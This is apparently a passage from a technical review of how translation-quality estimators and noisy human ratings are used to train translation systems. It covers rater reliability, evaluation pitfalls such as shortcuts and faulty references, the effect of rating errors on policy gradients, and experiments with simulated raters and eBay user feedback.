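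MetricX shows the same effect at constant size. The 2024 version used an older language model with 13 billion parameters. Switching to Gemma 3, along with some changes to the recipe, raised accuracy by almost four points for Japanese–Chinese but by less than one for English–Spanish. Juraska and colleagues suspect that Gemma is better at Japanese or Chinese.

Pretraining also reduces the number of ratings an estimator needs. In *Beyond Scalar Scores*, Sindhujan, Koushik and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of 5,000 English–Malayalam translations and used 4,000 for training. Three people scored each translation and wrote a brief remark on its errors, such as "Missed some parts". The team's language models, with at most four billion parameters, outperformed larger models and the leading learned metrics on this language pair. Their reward allows for imprecise human scores, for instance by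 giving full marks on one component to any prediction in the same band as the raters' average, such as 71 to 90. However, the prompt shows the model the raters' remarks on the translation it has to score. An estimator that scores new translations during training would have no such remarks, so it could be less accurate.

Some estimators aren't trained on ratings at all. Garland and Berger (*Pterodactyl*, 2026) entered a prompt for GPT-5.4 in WMT's 2026 competition. They used earlier ESA ratings only to choose among prompts, and discarded any prompt that was no better than two learned metrics at separating good translations from bad. Raters disagree about where "good" begins, so Garland and Berger preferred a prompt whose results hardly changed when they moved that threshold.

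These comparisons fit the 2018 results, where the shortage of examples seemed to matter more than the raters' disagreements, but none of them varies the number of ratings alone.

### Predicting the disagreement as well

All the estimators so far output a single number, whether the raters were unanimous or hopelessly split. Zerva, Glushkova and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Uncertainty in Machine Translation Evaluation*, changed COMET so that it predicts a score μ and a standard deviation σ for each translation. The loss for a human score q becomes

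loss = (q − μ)² / (2σ²) + ln σ

If the prediction is 20 points off, the loss is 4.3 with a σ of 10, 3.5 with a σ of 20 and 3.8 with a σ of 40. The loss is lowest when σ matches the size of the model's typical error. A large σ also shrinks the squared-error term, so examples with unpredictable ratings have less influence on what the model learns. If σ were the same for every translation, the loss would amount to ordinary squared error.

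A second version learns σ from the raters themselves. Its targets are the mean and the variance of several people's scores for the same translation. A third trains a separate model to predict how wrong plain COMET will be. Zerva and colleagues compared all three with two older techniques, which estimate uncertainty from how much the predictions of several models, or of one model with random parts switched off, differ from each other. These are the results for MQM ratings from 2021:

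| Method | Correlation of predicted and human scores | Correlation of predicted uncertainty and actual error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain COMET | 0.377 | – |
| One model, 100 runs with random parts off | 0.460 | 0.179 |
| Five separately trained models | 0.479 | 0.128 |
| Predicts its own σ | 0.445 | 0.307 |
| Learns σ from the raters' disagreement | 0.443 | 0.296 |
| Second model predicts the errors | 0.377 | 0.285 |

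The new methods are clearly better at indicating when a score is unreliable, although a correlation of 0.3 leaves most errors unexplained. They also need much less computation than 100 runs.

They probably did not make the scores themselves more accurate. The result rose from 0.377 to 0.445, but averaging five models raised it more. Plain COMET may also have lacked the extra training on MQM ratings that most of the others received, since its result is the same as that of the method with a second model, which used those ratings only to train the second model. On plain scores from 2020, where the training did not differ in this way, COMET reached 0.444 with and without a predicted σ.

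A predicted σ also covers only one kind of uncertainty, the disagreement among raters. For English–Russian, it stayed about the same when the text changed from news, which the model was trained on, to TED talks, which it wasn't. Only the second model's predicted uncertainty increased. An estimator that learns how much raters disagree can therefore still predict low uncertainty when it misjudges unfamiliar translations.

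Learning from the raters' disagreement requires more than one rating per translation. Zerva and colleagues found so few such examples that they could test this approach only on a small scale. An estimator trained this way would have to ignore about four fifths of the rated segments in WMT's 2026 data. *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (2025) suggests using a model's own uncertainty instead to predict where people will disagree. As evidence, it reports that several methods correlated better with human error marks as more raters, up to six per language, contributed to them. But a count over six people is steadier than one person's marks, so the correlation would probably rise for any method that detects errors at all.

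### Labels from a model instead of people

In 2026, two groups questioned whether human labels are worth using for training. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes a translation model from Cohere that can also mark errors and score translations. In preliminary experiments, training on human labels alone barely improved on the baseline and left the model far behind the best systems. The team suspected that inconsistent labels were the cause and had a strong language model mark and score real machine translations instead. Tom Kocmi, the lead author, also led the work on ESA, so he knows such ratings well. However, the paper covers the problem with human labels in only two sentences and reports no figures and no test of whether inconsistency was the cause.

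Lyu, Song and Qu (2026), in *Is Human Annotation Necessary?*, compared training a language model, Qwen3-30B, on human error marks with training it on its own marks. Both used about 203,000 translations with MQM ratings from 2020 to 2023. To produce its own marks, the model marked each translation 256 times with a lot of randomness. For each translation, the team kept the set of marks that overlapped most with the others on average. They trained the model on these sets, then repeated the process with the improved model. They tested the trained models against professionals' MQM ratings from 2024.

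| Training labels | Order of systems | Order of single translations | Overlap with human marks (SoftF1) | Overlap with human marks (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.851 | 0.518 | 0.874 | 0.396 |
| Human | 0.826 | 0.571 | 0.915 | 0.454 |
| Own consensus, round 1 | 0.851 | 0.578 | 0.920 | 0.497 |
| Own consensus, round 2 | 0.862 | 0.564 | 0.939 | 0.560 |
| Own consensus, round 3 | 0.857 | 0.530 | 0.939 | 0.577 |

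Human labels improved the ranking of single translations by five points and brought the marks closer to those of other professionals, in contrast to Cohere's experience. But the model's own labels worked at least as well after one round, and were better for finding errors after two.

The comparison is uneven because each machine label is a consensus of 256 attempts, while the human labels come from far fewer people. A consensus removes random noise, just as averaging does, so marks that sixteen raters agreed on might have done much better than one rater's marks. Lyu and colleagues also used SoftF1 both to choose the labels and to judge the result. This favours their method on that measure, but the gains in ordinary F1 are too large for it to explain everything.

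The labels also took a lot of computation. The experiments used 48 GPUs for about ten weeks, or roughly 80,000 GPU-hours for all the models trained, and most of that time went into generating the samples. Professionals would need about 2,800 hours to rate 203,000 translations at 49 seconds each, the median time in the 2024 test of MQM.

A consensus keeps any errors the model makes consistently. If Qwen overlooks a certain kind of mistranslation in all 256 attempts, the label will omit it, and training will make Qwen more likely to overlook it again. This may have happened in the third round, when the model's marks overlapped with human ones at least as well as before, but its ranking of single translations lost most of its earlier improvement. Lyu and colleagues noticed the drop because they had human ratings to test against.

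An estimator trained on labels from a stronger model also learns that model's weaknesses. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025) reports that large language models were good at ranking systems, but learned metrics and other baselines with access to a reference did better on single segments, which are what an estimator learns from. The gap may be smaller with the models of 2026. That year, when Cohere's team used a language model's verdicts as the reward for their translator, quality fell in a few languages with little training data. In Cohere's report, Kocmi and colleagues attribute this to the judge's weakness in those languages. Human ratings are also scarcest for these languages, so the error is least likely to be noticed there. Labels may also favour translations that resemble the judge's own, as GPT-4's scores seemed to do.

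MetricX's artificial examples avoid this problem. Someone who deletes a clause from a translation knows it is missing, so the low score doesn't depend on a rater or model noticing. Such examples work only for faults that a program can produce on demand, which excludes most of what professional raters disagree about.

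## Testing whether the estimator has recovered the human judgement

A large enough estimator can reproduce its training ratings almost exactly, including their errors. Researchers therefore test whether it has learned to judge translations by holding back some of the rated translations, having the estimator score them, and comparing its scores with the human ratings. All translations of the same source must be in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the estimator can learn in training that translations of a particular sentence usually get low ratings, and use that in the test. WMT avoids this by testing on new texts every year.

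### Ranking systems and ranking translations

Researchers can compare the estimator with human raters on whole systems or on single translations. For systems, they average the scores over hundreds of segments and check whether the estimator ranks the systems in the same order as the raters. For single translations, they take two translations of the same source and check whether the estimator gives a higher score to the one the raters preferred.

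An estimator can compare systems well but single translations poorly, because averaging reduces its random errors. Suppose one system should score three points higher than another on every sentence, and the estimator's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 15 points. On a single sentence, it will pick the better translation 56% of the time, barely better than chance. Over 400 sentences, the typical error in the difference between the two systems' average scores shrinks from 21 points to about 1, and the estimator will pick the better system more than 99% of the time.

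Training depends on the harder task, because the rewards have to distinguish between several sampled translations of the same source. These samples come from the same system and may differ by only a few words, so they are probably even harder to rank than WMT's test translations, which come from about 20 systems per language pair.

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* has results for both tasks. The measure for systems, soft pairwise accuracy, also takes into account how certain each difference between two systems is. The measure for single translations is the share of pairs that the estimator puts in the same order as the rater, with ties counting as a possible answer. These are averages over 14 language pairs:

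| Estimator | What it receives besides the translation | Order of systems | Order of translations of one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | source | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4, prompted | source | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| MetricX-25, version without reference | source | 0.681 | 0.524 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | source | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| COMET-22 | source and reference | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| chrF | reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
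| BLEU | reference | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| Sentinel, translation only | nothing | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| Sentinel, source only | source, but no translation | 0.509 | 0.193 |

GPT-4.1 ranked systems most accurately of the 45 estimators in the comparison, but it ordered single translations less accurately than BLEU. The estimator in the last row receives only the source, so it gives all translations of that source the same score. In the right-hand column, it is therefore right only when the rater's scores are tied too, in about 19% of pairs. Random guessing without ties would get half of the remaining pairs right, or about 40%. Claude 4 did worse than that, presumably because prompted models give many translations the same round score. That would also be a weakness in a reward, because the translator can't learn which of its samples is better when their rewards are equal.

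The success of chrF and BLEU surprised the organisers. They point out that the test had harder texts, longer segments, fewer segments per language pair and more varied languages than in earlier years. Some of the translation systems had also been tuned to score well on learned metrics. Without those systems, COMET-22's accuracy at ranking systems rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while chrF's hardly changed. An estimator can therefore look less accurate than it is when the test includes systems tuned to score well on it. Even when chrF and BLEU rank systems well, they can't be used to reward translations of new texts that have no reference translation.

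These are the latest complete results, although models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 are now well behind the best. For its next competition, WMT (2026) added a task in which estimators identify error-free segments. Garland and Berger, who took part, say the official results are still to come.

### The ceiling that noisy ratings impose

A low correlation with human ratings can be the fault of the ratings. Suppose that each rating y is the sum of the deserved score t and an error e that is unrelated to t. The reliability R of the ratings is then the share of their variance that comes from deserved scores:

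R = Var(t) / Var(y)

A perfect estimator would always output t. Its correlation with the ratings is

Cov(t, y) / √(Var(t) × Var(y))

Since e is unrelated to t, the covariance of t and y is just Var(t), so the correlation simplifies to

√(Var(t) / Var(y)) = √R

No estimator that predicts only from the source and the translation can be expected to do better, because it has no way of knowing a rater's random errors. Two raters who are equally reliable and make independent errors correlate at only R, because both of them add noise. For the standardised star ratings from 2018, the rough estimates of reliability give these ceilings:

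| Ratings averaged per translation | Correlation between two such averages (R) | Correlation of a perfect estimator with one average (√R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| 16 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

An estimator that correlates at 0.45 with single ratings has therefore reached 85% of the highest possible correlation, but one that correlates at 0.45 with averages of sixteen ratings has reached less than half. A correlation shows little about the estimator unless the researchers also report how reliable the test ratings are.

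The ceiling also depends on the protocol. In the 2024 comparison of ESA with MQM, the scores from two groups of raters correlated at 0.48 under ESA and 0.28 under MQM, which would put the ceilings at 0.69 and 0.53. An estimator could therefore seem to improve just because the organisers changed the protocol. Dividing the estimator's correlation by √R corrects for this, but only roughly, because R is an estimate. Measures based on the order of pairs also have a ceiling, but this formula doesn't give it.

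### Do estimators now match people?

In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) tested human raters in the same way as automatic metrics to find out how much room for improvement is left. The best metrics often ranked level with the raters or higher, but Proietti and colleagues give several reasons for caution about declaring human parity.

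The formula for the ceiling suggests one such reason, which is that parity is easy to reach when ratings are unreliable. Suppose an estimator correlates at 0.7 with the deserved scores. Single ratings of reliability 0.28 correlate at 0.53 with the deserved scores, so the estimator's correlation with those ratings will be 0.7 × 0.53, or 0.37. Two raters correlate with each other at only 0.28, so the estimator agrees with a rater more than another person does. It also tracks the deserved scores better than a single rater does. But the average of sixteen raters correlates with the deserved scores at 0.93, well above the estimator's 0.7.

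The calculation also assumes that raters make independent errors. If they share an error, an estimator that copies it will look better than one that is right. Suppose a fifth of the variance that raters share comes from a preference unrelated to quality, such as a liking for literal translations. An estimator that always gave the deserved score would then correlate at only 0.83 with the average of sixteen ratings, while one that also copied the preference could reach 0.93.

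Almaghout and colleagues compared people with four language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. They replaced one person's ratings with a model's and checked how α changed. On WMT's ESA ratings from 2025, they tested 44 combinations of language pair and domain:

| Model | Agreed with raters significantly more than raters did with each other | Significantly less |
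|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 20 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 6 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3 | 28 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3 | 32 |

The models did better on the part of Apple's MQM data that covers translations between two languages other than English. There, all except DeepSeek agreed with the raters more than the raters agreed with each other. But the raters also agreed with each other least on these translations, so the models' advantage comes at least partly from weak human ratings. Almaghout and colleagues warn against concluding that a model can replace people in such cases.

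A model can still help find the problem when human raters disagree. For English–Hindi and English–Thai, where the two rounds of human ratings did not agree, Gemini agreed much better with one round than the other, so Almaghout and colleagues suspect a fault in one of the rounds. This difference is a reason to check the ratings, but it doesn't prove which round was wrong, because the model and one group of raters could have made the same mistake.

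The Egyptian Arabic translations show the opposite pattern, with raters agreeing with each other but not with the models. The raters' α exceeded 0.90 because they gave zero, as instructed, to the many translations in Modern Standard Arabic. The models received the same instruction but gave these translations high scores, as they were accurate apart from being in the wrong variety, and the models' agreement with the raters was negative. The raters were right because the task was to translate into Egyptian Arabic. Their high α doesn't show this, since it would have been just as high if they had all applied a mistaken instruction.

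WMT's organisers noticed the same problem in 2025. They tested how well estimators could identify translations that a rater had scored below 10, using F1, which combines the share of bad translations found with the share of warnings that were correct. For Egyptian Arabic, a second rater reached 98%, the best estimators 84% and Claude 4 77%. Most of the translations were that bad, so flagging all of them would give about 75%, only slightly below Claude 4's score. The baseline that received only the source reached 76%. WMT's automatic filter had also let the systems that produced these bad translations through to the human evaluation.

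*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) combines a few human ratings with many automatic scores to compare systems. In the simplest version, if an estimator scores one system four points above another over thousands of segments, but overstates that lead by one point on the segments that people rated, the corrected lead is three points. This removes the estimator's bias relative to the raters, but not errors that the raters share.

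Gao and colleagues show that the share of human ratings this saves is approximately r², where r is the correlation between the raters' and the estimator's score differences for two systems on the same segments. A correlation of 0.5 saves about a quarter of the ratings. The same ceiling applies here, so if the raters' score differences have a reliability of 0.28, even a perfect estimator saves only about 28%, because the remaining variance is noise in the ratings.

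### Finding the errors

An estimator that gives sensible scores may not be able to locate the errors in a translation. In WMT's 2025 competition, estimators had to mark which characters in each translation were wrong and how severe the errors were. They got half credit for a correctly marked character if they gave the wrong severity. The best entry had an average F1 of 13.5%. The organisers report an F1 of 47.5% for a second human rater, although their figures for the 14 individual language pairs average 40%.

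Much of the second rater's lead over the best entry comes from four language pairs. In translations into Egyptian Arabic, Bhojpuri, Serbian and Maasai, raters often marked entire segments as wrong, so their marks could easily overlap. Across the other ten pairs, the second rater still averages 27% and the best entry 10%, but for English–Japanese and English–Chinese the second rater reaches only 12%.

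Newer models tested against better ratings have done much better. In *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), three professional linguists marked the errors in 600 English–Russian translations. Two linguists' marks were the standard for scoring the third linguist, the other raters and the models. Any overlap, even of one character, counted as a match, so the figures are not comparable with WMT's.

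| Who marked the errors | Share of the experts' errors found | F1 | Better translation identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third expert | 46.8% | 45.5% | 75.3% |
| Rater without translation training, side by side | 39.3% | 42.8% | 68.0% |
| WMT's own rater | 12.3% | 20.6% | 42.7% |
| xCOMET-XXL | 18.3% | 24.3% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 with the best prompt | 51.5% | 48.7% | 67.0% |
| Three models combined | 60.3% | 52.1% | 69.3% |

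The combined models found more of the experts' errors than another expert did, but were worse at deciding which of two translations was better, which is what a reward estimator has to do. Popov and colleagues chose their prompts partly by testing them on these translations, so the models may do somewhat worse on others.

WMT's raters missed most of the errors, but 62% of the errors they marked matched an expert's. If WMT's raters also missed many errors in other languages, an estimator that finds a real error will often lose points for it. A second WMT rater loses fewer points because they also mark few errors. Part of the gap between estimators and human raters in the 2025 competition may therefore come from errors missing from WMT's ratings.

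### Shortcuts

An estimator can agree with raters without comparing the translation with its source. Two baselines in WMT's competition, called sentinels, test for this by withholding information that a proper judgement requires. One receives only the translation, so it can assess fluency but not whether the meaning is right. It ordered single translations slightly more accurately (0.494) than COMETKiwi-22 (0.484) or GPT-4.1 (0.489). Those estimators may still use the source, but their accuracy on this test is no evidence that they do. WMT's challenge sets, collections of examples built to expose weaknesses, also show that current estimators can overrate fluent text with irrelevant content.

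The other sentinel predicts quality from the source sentence alone. Difficult sentences tend to get worse translations, so its predictions can correlate with ratings when a test mixes translations of many sources. Such an estimator would be useless in training, where the translator has to choose between versions of the same sentence. WMT therefore compares only translations of the same source sentence.

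Length can work as a shortcut in the same way. MQM penalties add up over a longer text, so an estimator could predict much of the difference in score between long and short segments by counting words. Comparing translations of the same source removes most of the benefit of counting words, since their lengths are usually similar.

These tests can't reveal problems that both the estimator and the raters overlook. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* compared translations of whole documents with mixed versions that should have been less coherent. Raters gave the coherent versions an average of 86.1 and the mixed ones 86.9. None of the 14 automatic metrics favoured the coherent versions by any meaningful amount either. An estimator that ignores coherence would therefore still agree well with these raters.

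### Faulty references and altered names

References can also make a test misleading. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined references that professionals had rated with MQM alongside the machine translations. In 2022 and 2023, a human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs. In 2024, the best machine translation ranked above the reference in all three pairs. Depending on the language pair and year, raters had marked errors in 19% to 87% of the reference segments.

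In WMT's 2025 results, BLEU, chrF and three similar measures were about 0.15 less accurate at ranking systems in the language pairs with the worst references than in those with the best. COMET-22, which also uses the source, was only 0.04 less accurate. For 2026, WMT stopped having translators write references from scratch and planned to use corrected machine translations or synthetic references instead.

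Kim and colleagues also damaged references on purpose and checked whether metrics then wrongly gave an unchanged translation a higher score. Most kinds of damage, such as typing errors or a reversed negation, rarely raised the learned metrics' scores, but replacing names raised them in 27% of segments for xCOMET-XXL and 23% for MetricX-24-XXL. With the fewest names replaced, the figures were 38% and 30%. Kim and colleagues conclude that no metric detects altered names, which goes too far, because both metrics' scores fell in most segments.

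The results for chrF cast doubt on the experiment. Replacing names in the reference raised the chrF score in 98% of segments, by 43 points on average. chrF counts shared character sequences, so a wrong name in the reference should normally lower the score of a translation that has the right one. The rise was largest when the fewest names changed. GPT-5.5 produced the altered references, and it may have made them closer to the translations in other respects. If so, the learned metrics' mistakes may have had less to do with names than it appeared.

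These changes don't affect the input of a reward estimator that works without references, so its test has to change the names in the translation instead. Kim and colleagues' results for references in the wrong language are still a useful warning. MetricX's score fell by 7.1 points on average when the reference was a different sentence in the right language, but by only 0.8 when the reference was in another language. A multilingual model may recognise the meaning and give too little weight to the language, as the four language models did with Egyptian Arabic.

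### A checklist before using an estimator as a reward

- Test the estimator on sources that it has not trained on, and keep all translations of a source together.
- Collect several ratings for each test translation, estimate their reliability R, and compare the estimator's correlation with √R.
- Have it order several translations of the same source, sampled from the system it will train.
- Compare it with baselines that receive only the translation, only the source or only the length.
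- Change a name or number, reverse a negation, delete a clause or switch to the wrong language variety in good translations, and check that the score falls each time.
- Look at each language and domain separately, since a good average can hide a failure like the one with Egyptian Arabic.
- Ask more careful raters to check a few hundred of the translations that the estimator scores highest.

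## What noisy ratings do to a translator trained on them

A translation system trains on the score it receives, whether from a person or an estimator. Random and systematic errors in that score have very different effects, and the formula for the training step shows why.

### From an error in the rating to an error in training

For a source x, let p(y|x) be the probability that the system produces the translation y, and let R(y) be the reward for y. Training should raise the average reward of the translations that the system samples. The policy gradient is the direction in which to change the system's parameters to achieve this:

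gradient = E[ R(y) × ∇ log p(y|x) ]

E stands for the average over sampled translations, and ∇ log p(y|x) is the direction that makes y more likely. Each training step uses only one or a few samples, so a single step may point the wrong way, but the steps point the right way on average.

Now suppose that raters give R(y) + e, where e is an error. The average step becomes

E[ R(y) × ∇ log p(y|x) ] + E[ e × ∇ log p(y|x) ]

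If the error averages zero for every translation, the second term is zero and the errors don't change the average step. The term is also zero if raters are equally generous to all translations of a source, because the probabilities sum to 1, so they cannot all rise together. But if the average error b(y) differs between translations, the system learns to maximise R(y) + b(y).

Suppose a system has two translations of a sentence and produces each half the time. A clumsy but complete one deserves a reward of 0.6, and a fluent one with a missing clause deserves 0.4. Training adjusts a single number, the log-odds of the complete translation, so ∇ log p is 0.5 for the complete translation and −0.5 for the other. Each step is the reward minus the average reward of 0.5, multiplied by ∇ log p. The step is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 if the system samples the complete translation and −0.1 × −0.5 = 0.05 if it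 samples the incomplete one, so the complete translation becomes more likely in both cases.

| Error in the ratings | Average step | Standard deviation of the steps | Steps in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.05 | 0 | 0% |
| Every rating 0.2 too high | +0.05 | 0 | 0% |
| Random, with a standard deviation of 0.3 | +0.05 | 0.15 | 37% |
| The same, averaged over 36 ratings | +0.05 | 0.025 | 2% |
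| Incomplete translation rated 0.3 too high | −0.025 | 0 | 100% |

When rating errors are random, more than a third of the training steps go the wrong way, but 36 ratings taken together almost always give the right direction. If raters overlook the missing clause, every step goes the wrong way.

Subtracting the average helps even when the ratings are perfect. Without it, the steps in the example would be +0.3 and −0.2, which still average 0.05 but vary far more. When Kiegeland and Kreutzer adapted a system to TED talks with BLEU as the reward, subtracting a running average raised its score from 22.62 to 24.53 BLEU.

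If ratings are just "good" or "bad", random errors shrink the average step by a factor that is easy to calculate. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards for language models, give it as

J = 1 − share of bad outputs approved − share of good outputs rejected

If raters approve 20% of bad translations and reject 30% of good ones, J is 0.5 and the system learns about half as fast. When J is 0, the system learns nothing, and when J is below 0, it learns the opposite of what it should. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, but also lower the final result when the amount of training is fixed. This applies to a company with a fixed number of ratings.

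### Simulated raters

In 2017, Nguyen and colleagues tested how much noise in its ratings a translation system can tolerate. They trained German–English and Chinese–English systems on TED talks, then continued training them on about 165,000 sentences for each language pair. The systems translated each sentence once and received one score, which was sentence BLEU distorted in three ways to imitate human raters.

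To imitate coarse ratings, they rounded the scores to between two and eleven levels. To imitate harsh or generous raters, they raised each score s, on a scale from 0 to 1, to a power ρ. With a ρ of 4, for instance, a score of 0.3 drops to 0.008. To imitate variable raters, they added random errors whose size they had fitted to the crowd workers' scores for 7,200 sentences. On a scale from 0 to 100, the standard deviation of these errors was

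σ(s) = 0.64s − 0.02 below 50, and 67 − 0.67s from 50 upwards

A translation with a score of 38, about the average for German–English before this training, therefore received ratings with a standard deviation of 24 points.

With undistorted scores, the average sentence BLEU rose by 2.82 points for German–English and 1.08 for Chinese–English. The distortions had these effects:

| Simulated ratings | Effect on the gain |
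|---|---|
| Six or more levels | None |
| Only 0 or 1 | Smaller, but still at least one point |
| 20% of the crowd workers' variance | None |
| The crowd workers' full variance | About 30% smaller for both language pairs |
| Two or five times that variance | Much smaller, but still a gain |
| Most harsh or generous raters | At most 10% smaller |
| Extremely harsh raters (ρ = 4) | Up to 35% smaller |

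With only one very noisy score per translation, the systems in Nguyen and colleagues' study still kept about 70% of the gain, or roughly 2.0 points for German–English and 0.8 for Chinese–English. Losing the other 30% is significant, so Nguyen and colleagues overstate their result when they write that realistic noise does not significantly reduce it. They also found variance to be the most harmful of the three distortions. They call their method robust, which is a fair description of how it handled coarse scores and most harsh or generous raters. Kreutzer and colleagues' 2020 survey of offline learning overstates the harm when it cites the study as an illustration of how badly translation systems handle human-level noise.

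The policy gradient explains why so much of the gain survived. The random errors averaged zero for each translation and largely cancelled out over 165,000 scores. Even the harsh raters kept translations in the right order, because raising scores to a power doesn't change their ranking. The simulation therefore left out the most dangerous kind of error, a shared preference for something other than quality. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge part of this in a footnote, saying that real noise probably depends on the text.

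The gains in the table also come mostly from familiar text, since the systems had already trained on over 95% of the sentences with their reference translations. On new talks, training with undistorted scores raised BLEU by 1.82 points for German–English and 0.86 for Chinese–English, and distorting the scores had effects similar to those in the table.

### A competition without human noise

A WMT competition the same year shows that learning from scores is difficult even when they contain no random noise. *A Shared Task on Bandit Learning for Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2017) describes how Amazon and Heidelberg University had systems translate about 1.3 million German product texts into English. For each translation, a program gave the system a sentence BLEU score from 0 to 1, but never the reference translation.

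The organisers' neural system averaged 0.171 per sentence without learning from the scores and 0.183 when it learned from them. Subtracting the running average should have helped, but it lowered the learning system's result to 0.164. The best entry, from the University of Maryland, averaged 0.191 and was essentially a fixed system. Its developers had selected the training sentences that most resembled product texts.

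*The UMD Neural Machine Translation Systems at WMT17 Bandit Learning Task* (Sharaf, Feng and colleagues, 2017) reports that this selection improved translation by about 1.5 BLEU. Adding reinforcement learning initially lowered performance by about 3 BLEU, because the system had to try less probable translations to learn. On the development data, it needed about 40,000 scores to recover. If those scores had come from real users, they would have seen worse translations than before during that time.

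The validity of the scores was also doubtful, because the references came from editors who had rewritten product texts to make them more readable. For example, the reference for "brenndauer: mindestens 40 stunden" was "40 hour minimum burn time", so the correct translation "burn time: at least 40 hours" would have scored poorly.

### Star ratings from eBay's users

Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, were the first to train a neural translation system on feedback from real users. On eBay's Spanish site, people who moved the mouse over a translated product title saw the English original and were invited to rate the translation out of five stars. The log contained 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles. About a third of the titles had more than one rating, and the researchers averaged these. More than half of all titles averaged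 five stars.

To check the ratings, three bilingual experts scored 1,000 of the titles using detailed instructions. They barely agreed with each other (Fleiss' κ of 0.12), although κ counts near misses as disagreements. Their average scores did not correlate with the users' (rank correlation of −0.05). Three other experts judged whether they agreed with each of 2,000 user ratings. By majority vote, they accepted only 42.3%, mostly high ratings.

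One disputed title offered beans in three colours, "yellow Berggold, purple King and green Top Crop". The translation left "Bean Bush" in English and moved "King" from the purple beans to the green ones. Users gave it one star and the experts gave it 4.66. One star may be harsh, but the errors would matter to a gardener, so the experts were not necessarily right whenever they disagreed with users.

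The researchers also trained a reward estimator on the stars. Its predictions for held-out titles had a correlation of only 0.12 with the users' ratings. A similar estimator trained on sentence BLEU reached 0.88, so a weak model alone doesn't explain the low correlation.

They then trained a translation system on the log. The system had already learned from 2.7 million general sentence pairs, none of them product titles. In the simplest method, training made each logged translation more likely if its rating was above the running average and less likely if it was below.

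| What the system learned from | BLEU | TER |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 28.38 | 57.58 |
| Star ratings | 28.19 | 57.80 |
| Shuffled star ratings | 28.19 | 57.64 |
| Star ratings and the estimator | 28.41 | 64.25 |
| Imitating all rated translations | 34.47 | 47.97 |
| Imitating those with five stars | 34.35 | 47.99 |
| Imitating a random subset of the same size | 34.16 | 48.12 |

For the third row, the researchers randomly reassigned the ratings to other translations. The result was the same as with the real ratings, so the system had learned nothing useful from the stars. Adding the estimator left BLEU about the same and made TER much worse.

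Training the translator to imitate only the five-star translations improved it by 6 BLEU. Imitating a random subset of the same size worked about as well, and imitating all the translations worked slightly better, but none of the differences among the three was significant. The gain came from the translations themselves, because eBay's production system, which generated them, was much better at translating product titles than the translator in the experiment.

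The learning method could learn from good scores. When the researchers replaced the stars with sentence BLEU scores for 62,162 titles, the system reached 30.19 BLEU, and when they shuffled those scores, it fell back to 28.20. This comparison is not quite fair to the users, because they rated another system's translations, while the BLEU scores were for the system's own output, which may be easier to learn from.

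### Clicks in search results

Kreutzer and colleagues had more success with a second log, from eBay's search. When a Spanish speaker searched for a product, eBay translated the query into English, found matching products and translated their titles into Spanish. If the user clicked on a title, eBay stored it with the query. After removing doubtful cases, the researchers had 164,065 query-title pairs.

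The system received a reward for using the words of the search query. For example, one user searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock) and clicked on a title that translated "lock" as "cerradura". In this case, the reward favoured "candado".

| What the system learned from | BLEU | TER | Query words in the translated title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 28.38 | 57.58 | 46% |
| Imitating all clicked titles | 34.39 | 47.94 | 63% |
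| Imitating titles with all the query words | 34.17 | 47.72 | – |
| Imitating a random subset of the same size | 34.13 | 48.27 | – |
| Imitation with a reward for query words | 34.52 | 46.91 | 68% |

The queries clearly helped with word choice, but imitation accounts for nearly all of the gain in BLEU (6.0 of 6.1 points). Some of the learned words were wrong for the context. In a title for make-up brushes, the system translated "foundation" as "fundación", which means a charitable institution.

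The useful information in the log came from the queries, which gave the system a few words of correct Spanish and so were closer to fragments of a reference translation than to ratings. Users had clicked on every title in the log, so the clicks themselves didn't distinguish good translations from bad ones. The result therefore doesn't show that clicks are better feedback than star ratings.

### Whether the stars were unreliable or invalid

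Kreutzer and colleagues describe the star ratings as unreliable, but add that the ratings may not have measured translation quality at all. Users saw a photo of the product beside the title and may have rated the product, its price or their purchase. If so, more ratings would not have helped, and eBay would have needed to change the question or the page.

The correlation of −0.05 with the experts is hard to explain by random noise alone. If users and experts judged the same thing with independent errors, their scores should correlate at about √(R₁ × R₂), where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two sets of scores. Even if a single rating from either group had a reliability of only 0.1, far below the 0.28 of the students in the other 2018 experiment, the average of three experts would have a reliability of 0.25. Most titles had just one user rating, so the expected correlation would be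 √(0.1 × 0.25), or 0.16. With 1,000 titles, the standard error is about 0.03, so −0.05 is far below the expected correlation.

The users' ratings were noisy but not entirely random. The estimator's correlation of 0.12 is small, but on 6,942 held-out titles it is about ten standard errors above zero, so something in the titles and translations predicted the stars. It may well have been the kind of product, since the stars had no relation to the experts' scores.

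The ratings therefore probably had both problems, a lot of noise and a weak signal that had little to do with translation. User agreement on the roughly 23,000 titles with several ratings would make this clearer, but Kreutzer and colleagues do not report it. If users agreed with each other there but not with the experts, validity would be the main problem.

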